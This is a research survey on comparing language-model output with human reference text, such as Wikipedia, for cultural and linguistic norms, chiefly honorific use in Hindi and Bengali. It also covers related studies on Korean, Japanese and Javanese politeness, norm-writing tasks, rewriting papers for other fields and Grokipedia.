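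However, a Wikipedia edition can cover many Western subjects without following Western norms. An Arabic article about a Bavarian village raises the share of Western content even if its author writes as other Arabic speakers do. The more practical danger for a study of norms is that the choice of subjects affects the averages. People from outside the culture made up 37.9% of the subjects in the Hindi sample and 46.5% in the Bengali one. If editors honour foreigners less often than their compatriots, an edition's overall rate depends partly on how many foreigners it covers. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the model and the corpus on the same people, or on people with the same traits.

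### How differently editions describe the same concept

Chen's study, published in August 2026, examined how differently 20 Wikipedia editions describe the same 150 concepts. It had 2,799 usable articles. Thirty concepts each came from religion, politics, science and technology, and popular culture, and the other 30 were neutral ones, such as chemical elements, colours and common animals.

Chen used an encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, even in different languages. Averaging the vectors of the sentences in an article's introduction gives one vector for the article. The raw distance between the articles on concept c in languages i and j is

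d(c, i, j) = 1 − cos(v_c,i , v_c,j)

where v_c,i is the vector for the article in language i, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

Raw distances are misleading because encoders match some pairs of languages better than others. For the neutral concepts, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian but 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese, 3.6 times as much. It is hard to believe that Hindi and Chinese editors disagree that strongly about oxygen. Chen therefore subtracts the average for the neutral concepts in the same pair of languages, b(i, j), to get the calibrated distance:

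e(c, i, j) = d(c, i, j) − b(i, j)

Suppose two articles on pilgrimage have a raw distance of 0.30. If one were in Persian and the other in Indonesian, the calibrated distance would be +0.193, so they would differ much more than articles on neutral subjects do in those languages. If one were in Hindi and the other in Chinese, it would be −0.089, so they would differ less than articles on neutral subjects do. Calibration also nearly removed the difference between related and unrelated languages. Raw distances averaged 0.177 within language families and 0.217 across them, while calibrated distances averaged +0.005 and +0.001.

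Articles on religion had an average calibrated distance of +0.034 with LaBSE, the study's main encoder. Chen repeated the analysis with two other encoders.

| Subject | LaBSE | MPNet | CMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +0.034* | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Politics | +0.005 | −0.026* | −0.042* |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | −0.019 | −0.041* |
| Science and technology | −0.024* | −0.032* | −0.063* |

With all three encoders, editions differed most about religion and least about science, and individual concepts ranked in much the same order. But the gap between religion and neutral subjects was significant only with LaBSE. Concepts within each subject also varied a lot. With LaBSE, editions differed most in how they described sacrifice (+0.115) and censorship (+0.108), while democracy (−0.068) was among the concepts they described most similarly.

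Chen also ran professionally translated passages through the encoder. Their content was the same in every language, yet the average distance was still 0.062, compared with 0.215 for the neutral articles. So the encoder alone accounts for less than a third of the neutral baseline, and most of the rest probably comes from editors writing independently. However, the differences between pairs of languages followed a similar pattern in the translated text (rank correlations of about 0.8), which suggests that the encoder causes most of these differences and that subtracting them is reasonable.

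Calibrated distance has not been checked against people's judgments of how much two articles differ. It also doesn't distinguish disagreement about a concept from a difference in emphasis. An article on sacrifice that concentrates on Eid and one that concentrates on ancient Greece would be far apart even if their authors agreed on everything. Still, if a model describes censorship differently in Turkish and Korean, a researcher can use calibrated distance to check whether the two Wikipedias already differ before attributing the difference to the model.

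The method is less suitable for norms of wording. LaBSE was trained on pairs of translations, and the plain and respectful Hindi sentences both translate into English as "She is a doctor". This training does little to separate the two forms, so two biographies could have nearly identical vectors even if only one uses the respectful form. Counting the verb forms is simpler and more reliable.

### Text that the model has already read

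*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia is in the training data of most large language models, so it is not independent of the models that researchers compare with it. How much this matters depends on what a study claims.

If models learn norms from web text, a model trained on Hindi Wikipedia should use honorifics the way Wikipedia's editors do, so overlap between the training data and the comparison text is part of the explanation. The same overlap makes the comparison too easy a test of whether the model has learned how Hindi speakers behave. The model may have copied the editors' habits, including any that other Hindi speakers don't share, and those habits would still count in its favour.

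Prompts about invented people don't remove the overlap between Wikipedia and the model's training data, because the model can still apply what it learned from biographies of real physicists to an invented one. A stricter test would use Wikipedia articles written after the training data ended, but those articles are the most likely to contain text written by a language model.

### Text that a model wrote

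In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two AI detectors on recently created articles. They set the detectors to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles and a smaller share of those in German, French and Italian. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education reports that a detector flagged a similar share of new articles from its training programmes since 2022 (178 of 3,078, or nearly 6%). The organisation has since warned its students against drafting text with AI, and it reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* that the flagged share has fallen every term since mid-2025.

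New articles are only a small part of Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates the impact of language models on Wikipedia articles at about 1% in certain categories.

All these figures depend on how much machine-written text the detectors miss. If we know the share of articles flagged, the true share follows from

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

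where the detection rate is the proportion of machine-written articles that the program catches. With 5% flagged and a false positive rate of 1%, the true share is 4.5% if the program catches 90% of machine-written articles, but 10.3% if it catches 40%.

The lower detection rate may be more accurate for text that people write with a model's help. Quaremba and colleagues tested four widely used detectors on English text from GPT-4o. All four were right more than 93% of the time when the model had been told only to write a Wikipedia article on a given title. On tasks that editors use models for, such as continuing a paragraph or making a sentence more neutral, accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

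Detection is even harder outside English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Binoculars, one of the two programs Brooks and colleagues used, caught only about 15% of the machine-written text in a test set of other languages. The lower figures for German, French and Italian Wikipedia may therefore partly reflect missed cases. None of these estimates covers Hindi or Bengali.

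Replacing Wikipedia with other recent web pages would probably make the problem worse. After correcting for detector errors, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the web pages they could sample in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The figure was 11.6% for the few hundred most central websites, but this isn't an estimate for Wikipedia alone, because the group includes WordPress.org and Yahoo as well as Wikimedia's sites. A web crawl can also pick up altered copies of Wikipedia articles, for example from the AI-generated encyclopedia Grokipedia.

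Wikipedia's editors have tightened their rules on AI-generated text. In August 2025, the English edition let administrators quickly delete some AI-generated articles, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* from Reporters' Lab. On March 20, editors approved a broader rule that prohibits using language models to write or rewrite articles, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

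Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the rule's two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another edition into English, if they follow the guidance on such translations. Editors who follow the rules can therefore still add model-generated wording.

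The ban applies only to the English edition, because each language community makes its own rules. But since October 8, 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has by default shown a warning in every language, including Hindi and Bengali, when someone pastes text that carries traces of a major chatbot. The warning won't appear if someone has retyped the text or removed the traces first.

Machine-written articles pull the reference corpus towards the models and so make the models look more accurate. Suppose that human editors use the respectful form at rate h, the model under test uses it at rate m, and a share c of the reference articles comes from models that behave like the one under test. The corpus then has a rate of (1 − c)h + cm, and the measured gap between corpus and model is

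(1 − c)(h − m)

A true gap of 20 points between model output and human-written articles would shrink to 19 if models wrote 5% of the articles in the comparison, and to 15 if they wrote 25%. If the share is close to current estimates, machine-written text can't explain a close match between a model and Wikipedia as a whole. It could matter more in a study of new articles, or of a small group such as recently added biographies of women, if editors had used models heavily to write them.

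Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can avoid nearly all text written by language models by using versions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But current models have almost certainly trained on those versions, so researchers would be testing the models on their own training data. To avoid both problems, researchers could pay a few hundred Hindi speakers to write short biographies of invented people by hand. This would produce far fewer texts than Wikipedia offers, but researchers could record who wrote each one and request as many biographies of elderly criminals and respected children as they needed.

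## Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali: Wikipedia compared with six models

The study by Mukherjee and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether models share an unstated norm with the people who wrote a reference corpus. All six models used honorifics differently from Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia, and the task affected whether they used respectful forms more or less often than Wikipedia's editors.

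### How Bengali marks respect

In Bengali, "she writes" is either *se lekhe* (plain) or *tini lekhen* (respectful). As in Hindi, both the pronoun and the verb ending change. But Hindi uses its plural forms to show respect, while Bengali has separate respectful forms. An ordinary "they write" is *tara lekhe*, with the plain ending, so someone counting Bengali verbs doesn't have to separate respect from number.

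Bengali usually leaves out "is", so in "She is a doctor" only the pronoun shows respect. A writer can avoid choosing between the honorific and ordinary pronouns by repeating the doctor's name. Avoiding the choice throughout a biography is much harder, because the endings of verbs such as "studied" and "wrote" show the level of respect even when the subject is a name.

### The corpus and its labels

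The researchers collected about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label whether each article used respectful or plain forms, along with eight features of its subject, including age, gender, fame and cultural origin. Labeling that many articles by hand would be impractical for a small team, but a model makes mistakes, and these affect every figure based on the labels.

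The labelling could have created some or all of the association between infamy and plain verb forms. If GPT-4o labelled a person's fame from the article itself, its input included the verb forms, and a plain verb might have made it more likely to label a disgraced politician "infamous" rather than "famous". Hiding the verb forms from the labeller, or taking the features from a separate database, would prevent this.

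### Testing whether a feature matters

The researchers used a chi-square test to check whether the choice of form is related to a feature. The test compares the observed counts (O) with the counts one would expect if the feature made no difference (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The Hindi sample had 83 infamous subjects. If editors treated them like everyone else, about 65 would receive respectful forms, since the overall rate was 77.9%. If only 50 did, the χ² summed over the four cells (infamous or not, respectful or plain) would be about 15. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the difference would be statistically significant.

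The test can detect much smaller differences between large groups than between small ones. With 5,000 people in each of two groups, rates of 78% and 76% would differ significantly, though few readers would notice the gap. The rate for the 83 infamous subjects would have to differ from the rate for the rest by about nine percentage points to be significant.

A chi-square test considers one feature at a time, but features overlap. If the women on Wikipedia are younger on average than the men, a difference by age could look like a difference by gender. The researchers therefore also used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each trait with the others held equal:

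log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σₖ bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of a respectful form, and xₖ is 1 if the subject has trait k and 0 otherwise. The coefficient bₖ is positive if the trait makes respectful forms more likely. The trait multiplies the odds of a respectful form by exp(bₖ).

### Whom Wikipedia's editors honour

Respectful forms were the usual choice in both languages, and more so in Bengali.

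| | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with respectful forms | 77.9% | 86.6% |
| Coefficient for subjects over 60 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Coefficient for subjects under 18 | −0.84 | −0.61 |

The age coefficients for elders and children differ by 1.14 in Hindi and 1.53 in Bengali. The odds of a respectful form were therefore about 3.1 times as high for an elder as for an otherwise similar child in Hindi, and about 4.6 times as high in Bengali. If a child had a 60% chance of receiving respectful forms, the elder's chance would be about 82% in Hindi and 87% in Bengali. Age clearly affects which form is used but falls far short of determining it.

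The Hindi figure for children comes from only 66 subjects. Its margin of error is about ±0.5, based on a rough calculation that ignores the other features. The true coefficient could be anywhere from about −1.3 to −0.35, so being under 18 might cut the odds by three-quarters or by less than a third.

Editors also used respectful forms less often for infamous people and for people from outside the culture, whom the paper calls "exotic". The abstract of Mukherjee and colleagues' paper makes the stronger claim that non-honorific forms "dominate" for infamous, juvenile and exotic subjects. That can't be literally true for foreigners in Bengali. Foreigners made up 46.5% of the Bengali sample, and only 13.4% of all its articles lacked respectful forms. Even if every one of those articles were about a foreigner, at least 71% of foreigners would still have received respectful forms.

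The lower rate for foreigners might be due to translation rather than editors' attitudes. Articles about foreigners are probably more likely to be translations from English, which lacks honorific verbs. Researchers could check this by comparing articles about similar foreigners that were created with and without Wikipedia's translation tool.

Men received respectful forms more often than women in both languages, and the difference was larger in Hindi. The regression rules out the other labelled features as the explanation, but only as far as the labels capture them. Because 97% of the Hindi subjects were labelled famous, the label barely distinguishes a prime minister from a minor actor. If editors use respectful forms more often for the most eminent people, and more of those people are men, part of the gender difference could come from a norm of honouring eminence rather than one of honouring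 men as such.

### Whether native speakers agree

The researchers also compared Wikipedia's choices with native speakers' preferences in 100 articles per language. The speakers preferred respectful forms in about 81% of the Hindi articles and 91% of the Bengali ones. Both figures are slightly higher than Wikipedia's rates, but the differences could be due to chance, since the margin of error in samples this small is about eight points for Hindi and six for Bengali.

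Speakers and editors can have similar totals and still disagree about individuals. In Hindi, editors used plain forms in about 22% of articles and speakers preferred them in about 19%. If those two sets had no articles in common, the groups would disagree on about 41% of the sample, even though their totals differed by only three points. The margin of error also doesn't account for how the speakers were chosen. A few educated volunteers could share a preference that most Hindi speakers don't have.

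The check still supports using Wikipedia as a reference for this norm. If editors had followed a convention specific to encyclopedias, such as using plain forms for everyone, it would have been visible even in 100 articles.

### Four ways to ask a model

Mukherjee and colleagues gave the six models, including GPT-4o, four tasks that test norm use. In two, the model wrote about a person directly in Hindi or Bengali. In the other two, it wrote a paragraph in English and then translated it. One task of each kind included a name, and the other did not.

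All six models used respectful forms less often than Wikipedia in both languages when they translated with a name. When they wrote directly without a name, four of the six used these forms more often than Wikipedia in both languages. A study that used only one of these tasks would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about most of the models from a study that used only the other.

The two tasks differ in whether the model translates and in whether it has a name, so this comparison alone doesn't show which difference lowered the rate. Translation is a plausible cause, because English "she is" is singular and a literal Hindi translation would keep the singular, which is also the plain form. But this can't be the whole explanation, since respectful forms in Bengali are not plurals and the models fell short there too. The models may also have learned from web pages whose translators, human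 or software, had the same trouble with English sources.

Another weakness of comparing overall rates is that the mix of subjects differed. The researchers chose a culturally balanced set for the models, whereas 37.9% of the subjects in the Hindi Wikipedia sample were foreigners. If "balanced" means half foreign, and editors honoured foreigners ten percentage points less often than compatriots, Wikipedia's rate for a similarly balanced set would be 76.7% instead of 77.9%. This correction is small, but a set with many more children or criminals than Wikipedia has would need a larger one.

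Coefficients avoid much of this problem, because they compare people who differ in one trait. The researchers also estimated them for the models, and GPT-4o's coefficients for gender and cultural origin differed from Wikipedia's. GPT-4o therefore differs from Wikipedia both in its overall use of honorifics and in how that use varies between men and women and between compatriots and foreigners.

### Slips in the paper

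The paper contains several slips that could mislead readers. Section 4.2 swaps the two Wikipedia rates, giving Hindi the higher one. The tables and the abstract correctly report that respectful forms are more common in Bengali. The captions of the model coefficient tables wrongly call the values percentages. A coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.6, but a reader who believed the captions would take it for a difference of half a percentage point.

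The paper also gives two figures for the number of subjects in the model tests. The abstract of the published version gives 1,000, but elsewhere the paper multiplies four tasks by two languages by 10,000 subjects and gets 40,000. The correct product is 80,000, or 8,000 with 1,000 subjects.

The number of subjects affects how precise the models' coefficients are. If a model used honorifics for about 80% of 500 men and 500 women, its coefficient for gender would have a margin of error of about ±0.3. With 10,000 subjects, the margin would be about ±0.1. If 1,000 is correct, a difference of 0.2 between a model's coefficient and Wikipedia's could easily be due to chance.

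### What the results imply about learning from web text

When writing Bengali without a name, four of the six models used respectful forms for more than 86.6% of their subjects. They had clearly learned to write about people respectfully by default, but the study can't show where they learned it.

Models could use respectful forms more often than Wikipedia does and still have learned them from the web. In the researchers' pilot study, newspapers used respectful forms for nearly everyone, so a model trained on both newspapers and Wikipedia should use them at a rate between the two. Always picking the most probable word would raise the rate further, as would training on ratings from people who prefer polite answers. All three explanations predict a rate above Wikipedia's, so the overall rate can't distinguish between them.

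GPT-4o's coefficients are more informative, because post-training that rewarded respect equally for everyone would multiply all the odds by the same factor and leave the coefficients unchanged. The differences in the gender and origin coefficients must therefore have another cause, unless they come from chance or mislabelling. GPT-4o may have learned from text whose writers treat women and foreigners differently from the way Wikipedia's editors do. Or its developers may have trained it to treat men and women alike, which may have carried over to Hindi verbs. Researchers could test the first possibility by estimating the same coefficients for newspapers, social media and a general web crawl, and checking which corpus the model resembles most.

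The results do count against a narrower claim, that models reproduce the norm of Wikipedia's editors. If they did, their rates would not move from one side of Wikipedia's to the other when the researchers changed the task, and their coefficients would be closer to Wikipedia's. The six models all predate the paper's publication in November 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with today's much stronger models, so it is unknown whether they would follow Wikipedia more closely.

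### Korean and Japanese

Most research on other languages tests whether models use the right form for the person they are addressing, not the person they are describing. In Korean, the verb suffix *-si-* marks respect for the verb's subject, much like the respectful endings in Hindi and Bengali. But the University of Illinois' *Investigation of nominal expressions in Korean* notes that *-si-* requires a subject who merits respect and is optional even then. Leaving it out is therefore not a clear sign of disrespect, which makes Korean a poor language in which to repeat the study. This is consistent with the mostly neutral forms that Mukherjee and colleagues found in Korean Wikipedia.

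Korean also has speech levels, which are sets of verb endings that depend on the speaker's relationship with the listener. There are six, though two are falling out of use, according to *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation of banking app CS* (2026). *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as an in-car assistant could keep to one of three assigned levels, and found that current models' control of the levels remains unstable. The test is strict, since one sentence at the wrong level fails the whole response. It also specifies which level to use, so it measures whether a model can follow that instruction, not whether it has learned when each level is appropriate.

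Their work on scoring is more relevant to the Hindi and Bengali study, because they also used language models as labellers. On their own, the models agreed with human annotators about Korean speech levels at a rate of 0.69, often confusing two neighbouring polite levels. Jeong and colleagues then added a simple program that checks the ending of each sentence, and agreement rose to 0.94. GPT-5-mini's agreement on the most formal level rose by 0.52. Labelling should be easier in Hindi and Bengali, where most biographies have only two forms to tell apart, but a similar check of verb endings would be an easy safeguard to add there too. It would work best in Bengali, where the respectful ending isn't also used for the plural.

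In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Korean testers also noticed that both models in their trial adjusted their honorific and informal tone to match the prompt's phrasing. They didn't measure the effect, but a Hindi or Bengali test prompt that uses a respectful verb for its subject could influence the answer in the same way.

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on translating five workplace e-mails by American employees into Japanese. One prompt only asked for a translation, another added that the recipient was a Japanese colleague, and a third explained the norms of Japanese business communication. The researchers coded the wording of the translations, and 50 native speakers rated their tone. Prompts tailored to the culture could improve the translations' cultural fit. An improvement from mentioning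 the Japanese recipient would suggest that the model had learned something about Japanese norms that it did not apply by default. An improvement from the third prompt is weaker evidence of learning, since that prompt supplied the norms. Five e-mails are too few to show how the model treats different kinds of people.

For *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (2026), Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues compiled human-annotated e-mails from six social-status contexts and built an automatic score for how well a model's e-mail suits the relationship between sender and recipient. They report that current models do not fully capture cultural nuance. Because the contexts vary in status, this design is closer to the Hindi and Bengali study than a test with one fixed level of politeness would be.

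### Javanese

Javanese shows respect mainly through its choice of words. In an example from *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for Indonesian languages, "me" is *aku* among friends and *kula* in formal speech. Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, distinguish four honorific levels. Respect for the listener and respect for the person spoken of can vary separately. The table illustrates this with the word for "eats" in the paper's versions of a sentence about a woman called Srini eating a meal.

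| | Plain towards Srini | Respectful towards Srini |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with the listener | *mangan* (Ngoko) | *dhahar* (Ngoko Alus) |
| Formal with the listener | *nedha* (Krama) | *dhahar* (Krama Alus) |

The two levels that use *dhahar* differ elsewhere in the sentence, for instance in the ending of the word for Srini's plate. Friends might use Ngoko Alus to talk about their teacher, so it resembles a respectful Hindi biography written in a relaxed style.

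The researchers asked seven models to identify the level of 4,024 sentences, mostly from a dictionary of speech levels. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 53.5%, and it never identified a single Ngoko Alus sentence correctly. Farhansyah and colleagues conclude that the models have a strong tendency to classify text as Ngoko, the most informal level. Their evidence is that the models scored best on Ngoko sentences, but a high score can also mean that a model recognises Ngoko well. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how often each model actually chose each label:

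| | Ngoko | Ngoko Alus | Krama | Krama Alus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share of sentences | 35% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 0% | 17% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 24% | 5% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Sailor2 8B | 88% | 1% | 8% | 3% |

The small models, Llama and Sailor2, chose Ngoko far too often. GPT-4o chose it only slightly too often, and Gemini chose it less often than it occurred. Both larger models greatly overused Krama Alus, the most respectful level. They could identify a sentence as respectful, but not how respectful it was or towards whom.

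In another task, the models wrote short conversations for 160 situations, such as a teacher asking a student what they had eaten. Each situation called for a particular level from each speaker, and a separate program judged which level the model had used. The models got the first speaker's level right in 41% to 49% of cases and the second speaker's in 55% to 60%. So many situations called for Ngoko that always writing Ngoko would have been right for 43% of first speakers and 61% of second speakers. No model beat that for the second speaker, and the best model beat it by less than six points for the first.

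Telling the models when to use each level didn't consistently help, whereas stating the custom in the prompt greatly improved the advice in Arif and colleagues' tests of social customs. The models' Javanese contained Indonesian words and grammatical mistakes, and instructions on when to use Krama Alus are of little use to a model that can't write it. A model that writes *hai* for a respected doctor in Hindi probably has a different problem, since it needs only one very common word to get the form right.

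Farhansyah and colleagues attribute the models' preference for Ngoko to the shortage of other speech levels in Javanese text. They count 89.2% of Javanese Wikipedia's text as Ngoko and 1.6% as Krama Alus. The small models' behaviour fits this imbalance, as one would expect if models learn frequencies from the web. But the researchers did not train a model on a different mixture of speech levels, and the classification results for GPT-4o and Gemini don't follow the corpus.

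A model could match Javanese Wikipedia perfectly and still fail the conversation test, because encyclopedia articles use much the same speech level for every reader and rarely show a student answering a teacher. Plays, novels and transcripts of real conversations would be better references for that norm, as long as they record who is speaking to whom.

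## Other ways to compare model text with human text

Most norms affect text in ways that are harder to count than Hindi verb endings, so researchers have looked for other comparisons. In each, the person and the model start from the same material, such as half a sentence or the plot of a film. But they never work under quite the same conditions, and any difference in conditions could explain the results without a difference in norms.

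### Continuing a human opening

Researchers can also give a model the beginning of a sentence that a person wrote and compare its continuation with the original. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) did this with 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia. Each opening was six to nine words long and named a person, profession, religion or political ideology, as in "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". To compare men and women, the researchers used only actors, so that differences between occupations wouldn't be mistaken for differences between the sexes.

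The models were GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, all very small by current standards. CTRL takes a code that specifies which part of its training text to imitate, so the researchers could make it write in the style of Wikipedia or of either of two Reddit forums. Programs then scored every human and machine continuation for sentiment, toxicity and regard, which is how favourably a text portrays its subject. Toxicity was uninformative because fewer than 0.5% of the texts from any source counted as toxic. Regard varied much more. The table gives the share of continuations with negative regard.

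| Source | Men | Women | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7.4% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-2 | 27.9% | 33.0% | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 7.3% | 5.4% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| CTRL, opinion forum style | 10.8% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 33.2% |

The paper concludes that most of the models were more biased than Wikipedia in every area studied. GPT-2 was more negative than Wikipedia about every group, but bias against a group means being more negative about it than about other groups. Wikipedia was 1.6 points more negative about men than about women, while GPT-2 was 5.1 points more negative about women. The gap between African and European Americans shrank from 1.3 points on Wikipedia to 0.3 in GPT-2.

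The counts of gendered words are mixed too. Among Wikipedia's sentences about science and technology, 54 had more male words than female ones and 6 had more female words, a ratio of 9 to 1. GPT-2 was slightly less skewed, at 7.5 to 1, although six sentences are too few to give a reliable ratio. In the arts, GPT-2 was more skewed than Wikipedia, at 2.2 to 1 compared with 1.5 to 1.

Some of these differences come from genre. The same model, CTRL, wrote more negatively in the style of the opinion forum than in the style of Wikipedia. Its Wikipedia-style text nearly matched the real sentences about men and women, but CTRL had trained on Wikipedia and may have memorized some of those sentences.

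The editors also had facts that the models lacked. Whoever wrote "On February 4, 2009, Debbie Allen was" knew what had happened to Allen that day, while GPT-2 had to make something up. If web pages that pair a date with a name are often crime reports, a grim continuation would reflect that pattern rather than an attitude toward Allen or women.

The design also suits base models better than today's assistants, which may respond to half a sentence by asking what the user wants.

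### Writing rules for the same story

A rule of thumb is a norm written as "It is [judgment] [action]", such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". Liu and colleagues took this format from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) for their film study, in which GPT-4o and people from four countries wrote down the norms behind the same plots.

Writing each norm as one judgment of one action makes norms from different writers easy to compare, because other people can rate each judgment. It also limits what a norm can include. For example, the rule "It is polite to use *hain* for a doctor" expresses approval but doesn't record how often people follow it.

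For each film, three people from its country each wrote three to five rules. GPT-4o wrote five rules when the prompt named no culture, and five more when prompted to answer "as someone with" the relevant cultural background. Five other people from that country then rated each rule from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how specific it was to their culture, and noted whether it reinforced a stereotype.

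GPT-4o's rules averaged at least 3.8 for accuracy in every country. They scored the same as the human rules for India and Iran and 0.2 points lower for China. But the human rules scored 0.17 points higher for cultural specificity in a regression. Naming the culture in the prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because the culture was already clear from the plots.

Generic rules can score well for accuracy because they apply in any country, as a rule against stealing does. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is accurate partly because some of its rules are accepted everywhere.

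The human writers also had more encouragement to be specific. To bring their cultural identity to mind, they first answered questions about five pictures of things such as their country's flag and festivals. They were then asked to write rules that fit their country's practices and to avoid generic statements. GPT-4o was given no pictures, and one of its two prompts didn't mention the culture. The annotators from the study's online platform also lived in English-speaking countries, and people who have moved abroad may be especially aware of what sets their first culture apart. These differences could have produced a gap as small as 0.17 points.

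Raters found the human-written rules more stereotypical than GPT-4o's. They also tended to see stereotypes in rules they considered specific to their culture (correlation 0.46), so GPT-4o may have avoided stereotypes partly by being vague.

Liu and colleagues suspected that developers' safeguards only mask stereotypes. To test this, they collected 338 rules, mostly those that raters had found most stereotypical, and had GPT-4o rate each rule's accuracy 30 times as a person from each country. Answering as a Chinese person, GPT-4o most often disagreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", whereas Chinese raters agreed moderately. When no country was named, it agreed strongly. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors should not live alone, but the Iranian raters were divided on this rule. Liu and colleagues take such answers as confirmation of their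 suspicion.

The paper argues mainly from four of the 338 rules, and only about five people rated each one. GPT-4o's prediction for India matched the Indian raters on one of the four, that it is commendable to marry within one's own religion. Because the rules were chosen for being stereotypical, the test can find stereotypes but can't show how common they are in the model's predictions generally. The paper still gives good evidence that a model can keep a stereotype out of its own writing and then use it to predict what people think, which a study of the written rules alone would have missed.

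### Rewriting a paper for another field

In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) studied fields of computer science, rather than countries, as communities with their own unwritten conventions. They surveyed 78 researchers and then interviewed ten who had rewritten papers for a different field. The interviewees brought different versions of the same introduction and explained what they had changed. One remembered upsetting reviewers by using the word "minorities", which marked the writer as an outsider.

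Starting from interviews makes it more likely that the researchers measure things that members of the community care about. Bhatt and colleagues turned the norms that they could measure into statistics, such as the length of an introduction, how readable it is and whether it mentions a figure. To measure jargon, they scored how closely each word w belongs to a field c with normalised pointwise mutual information:

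NPMI(w, c) = log[p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] / (−log p(w, c))

Here p(w, c) is the probability that a word picked at random from all the papers is w and comes from field c. The score is 0 if the word is as common in the field as in the whole collection, and 1 if the word appears only in that field and the field contains no other words. For example, if a field supplies 10% of all words, one word in 1,000 is "corpus", and half the uses of "corpus" are in that field, then p(w, c) is 0.0005. This is five times what it would be if the word and the field were independent, and the score is 0.21. An introduction's score is the average over its words.

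The researchers applied the measures to the introductions of 81,178 computer science papers from 11 fields. Many results matched the interviews. However, one interviewee believed that education researchers care less about numbers than language processing researchers do, but a high share of the sentences in education introductions contained quantitative evidence. The interviewee was either wrong about the norm or thinking of journals outside computer science.

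Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, then rewrote introductions from each field for every other field, producing 550,000 rewrites. Bhatt and colleagues report that the models adapted the vocabulary to the new field but changed everything else in the same direction regardless of field. For example, they always shortened the introductions. Machine learning introductions average 695 words, compared with 602 in the other fields, so rewriting for machine learning should usually add words. The GPT, Llama and Mistral models in the paper's main results instead cut an average of 364, 186 and 106 words from randomly chosen introductions.

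Even with vocabulary, the three models had only modest success. Machine learning introductions score 0.0108 on average for that field's jargon, and introductions from elsewhere score −0.0166. The models raised the score of random introductions by 0.0015 to 0.0045, or 5% to 16% of that gap. For language processing, they closed about a third of the corresponding gap.

It's hard to say how much a good rewrite should change, though. When an author rewrites a paper about classroom software for a machine learning conference, the topic stays the same, so many of the words have to stay too. The study compared each rewrite with the average human paper in the new field, but the ideal comparison would be a human rewrite of the same paper. The ten interviewees had such rewrites, but too few for statistics on this scale.

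The shortening may also be unrelated to research fields. Models may shorten most texts they rewrite, and dropping a reference to a figure is reasonable when the model can't see the figure. As a simple control, researchers could ask for a rewrite aimed at the paper's own field. If that version also lost 200 words, they could subtract the loss before judging how well the model adapts. Length is also a poor test of implicit norms because conferences set page limits explicitly.

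### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia seems ideal for comparing model text with human text, because a model wrote it and nearly all its original articles cover subjects that Wikipedia also covers. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles written by its model Grok. Musk considered Wikipedia biased and wanted to offer an alternative.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, scraped 99.8% of those articles within days. (Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise but did the study independently.) Of these, 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers cut each article into short passages and compared their vectors with those of the matching Wikipedia article, much as Chen compared language editions. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the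 others, where 1 is a perfect match. Articles without the notice could also contain copied text, such as one about an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's text, including the slip "Commissioned on 1996".

A passage copied from Wikipedia reflects the norms of Wikipedia's editors. Counting those norms as Grok's would mean comparing Wikipedia with itself, so the results would show close agreement.

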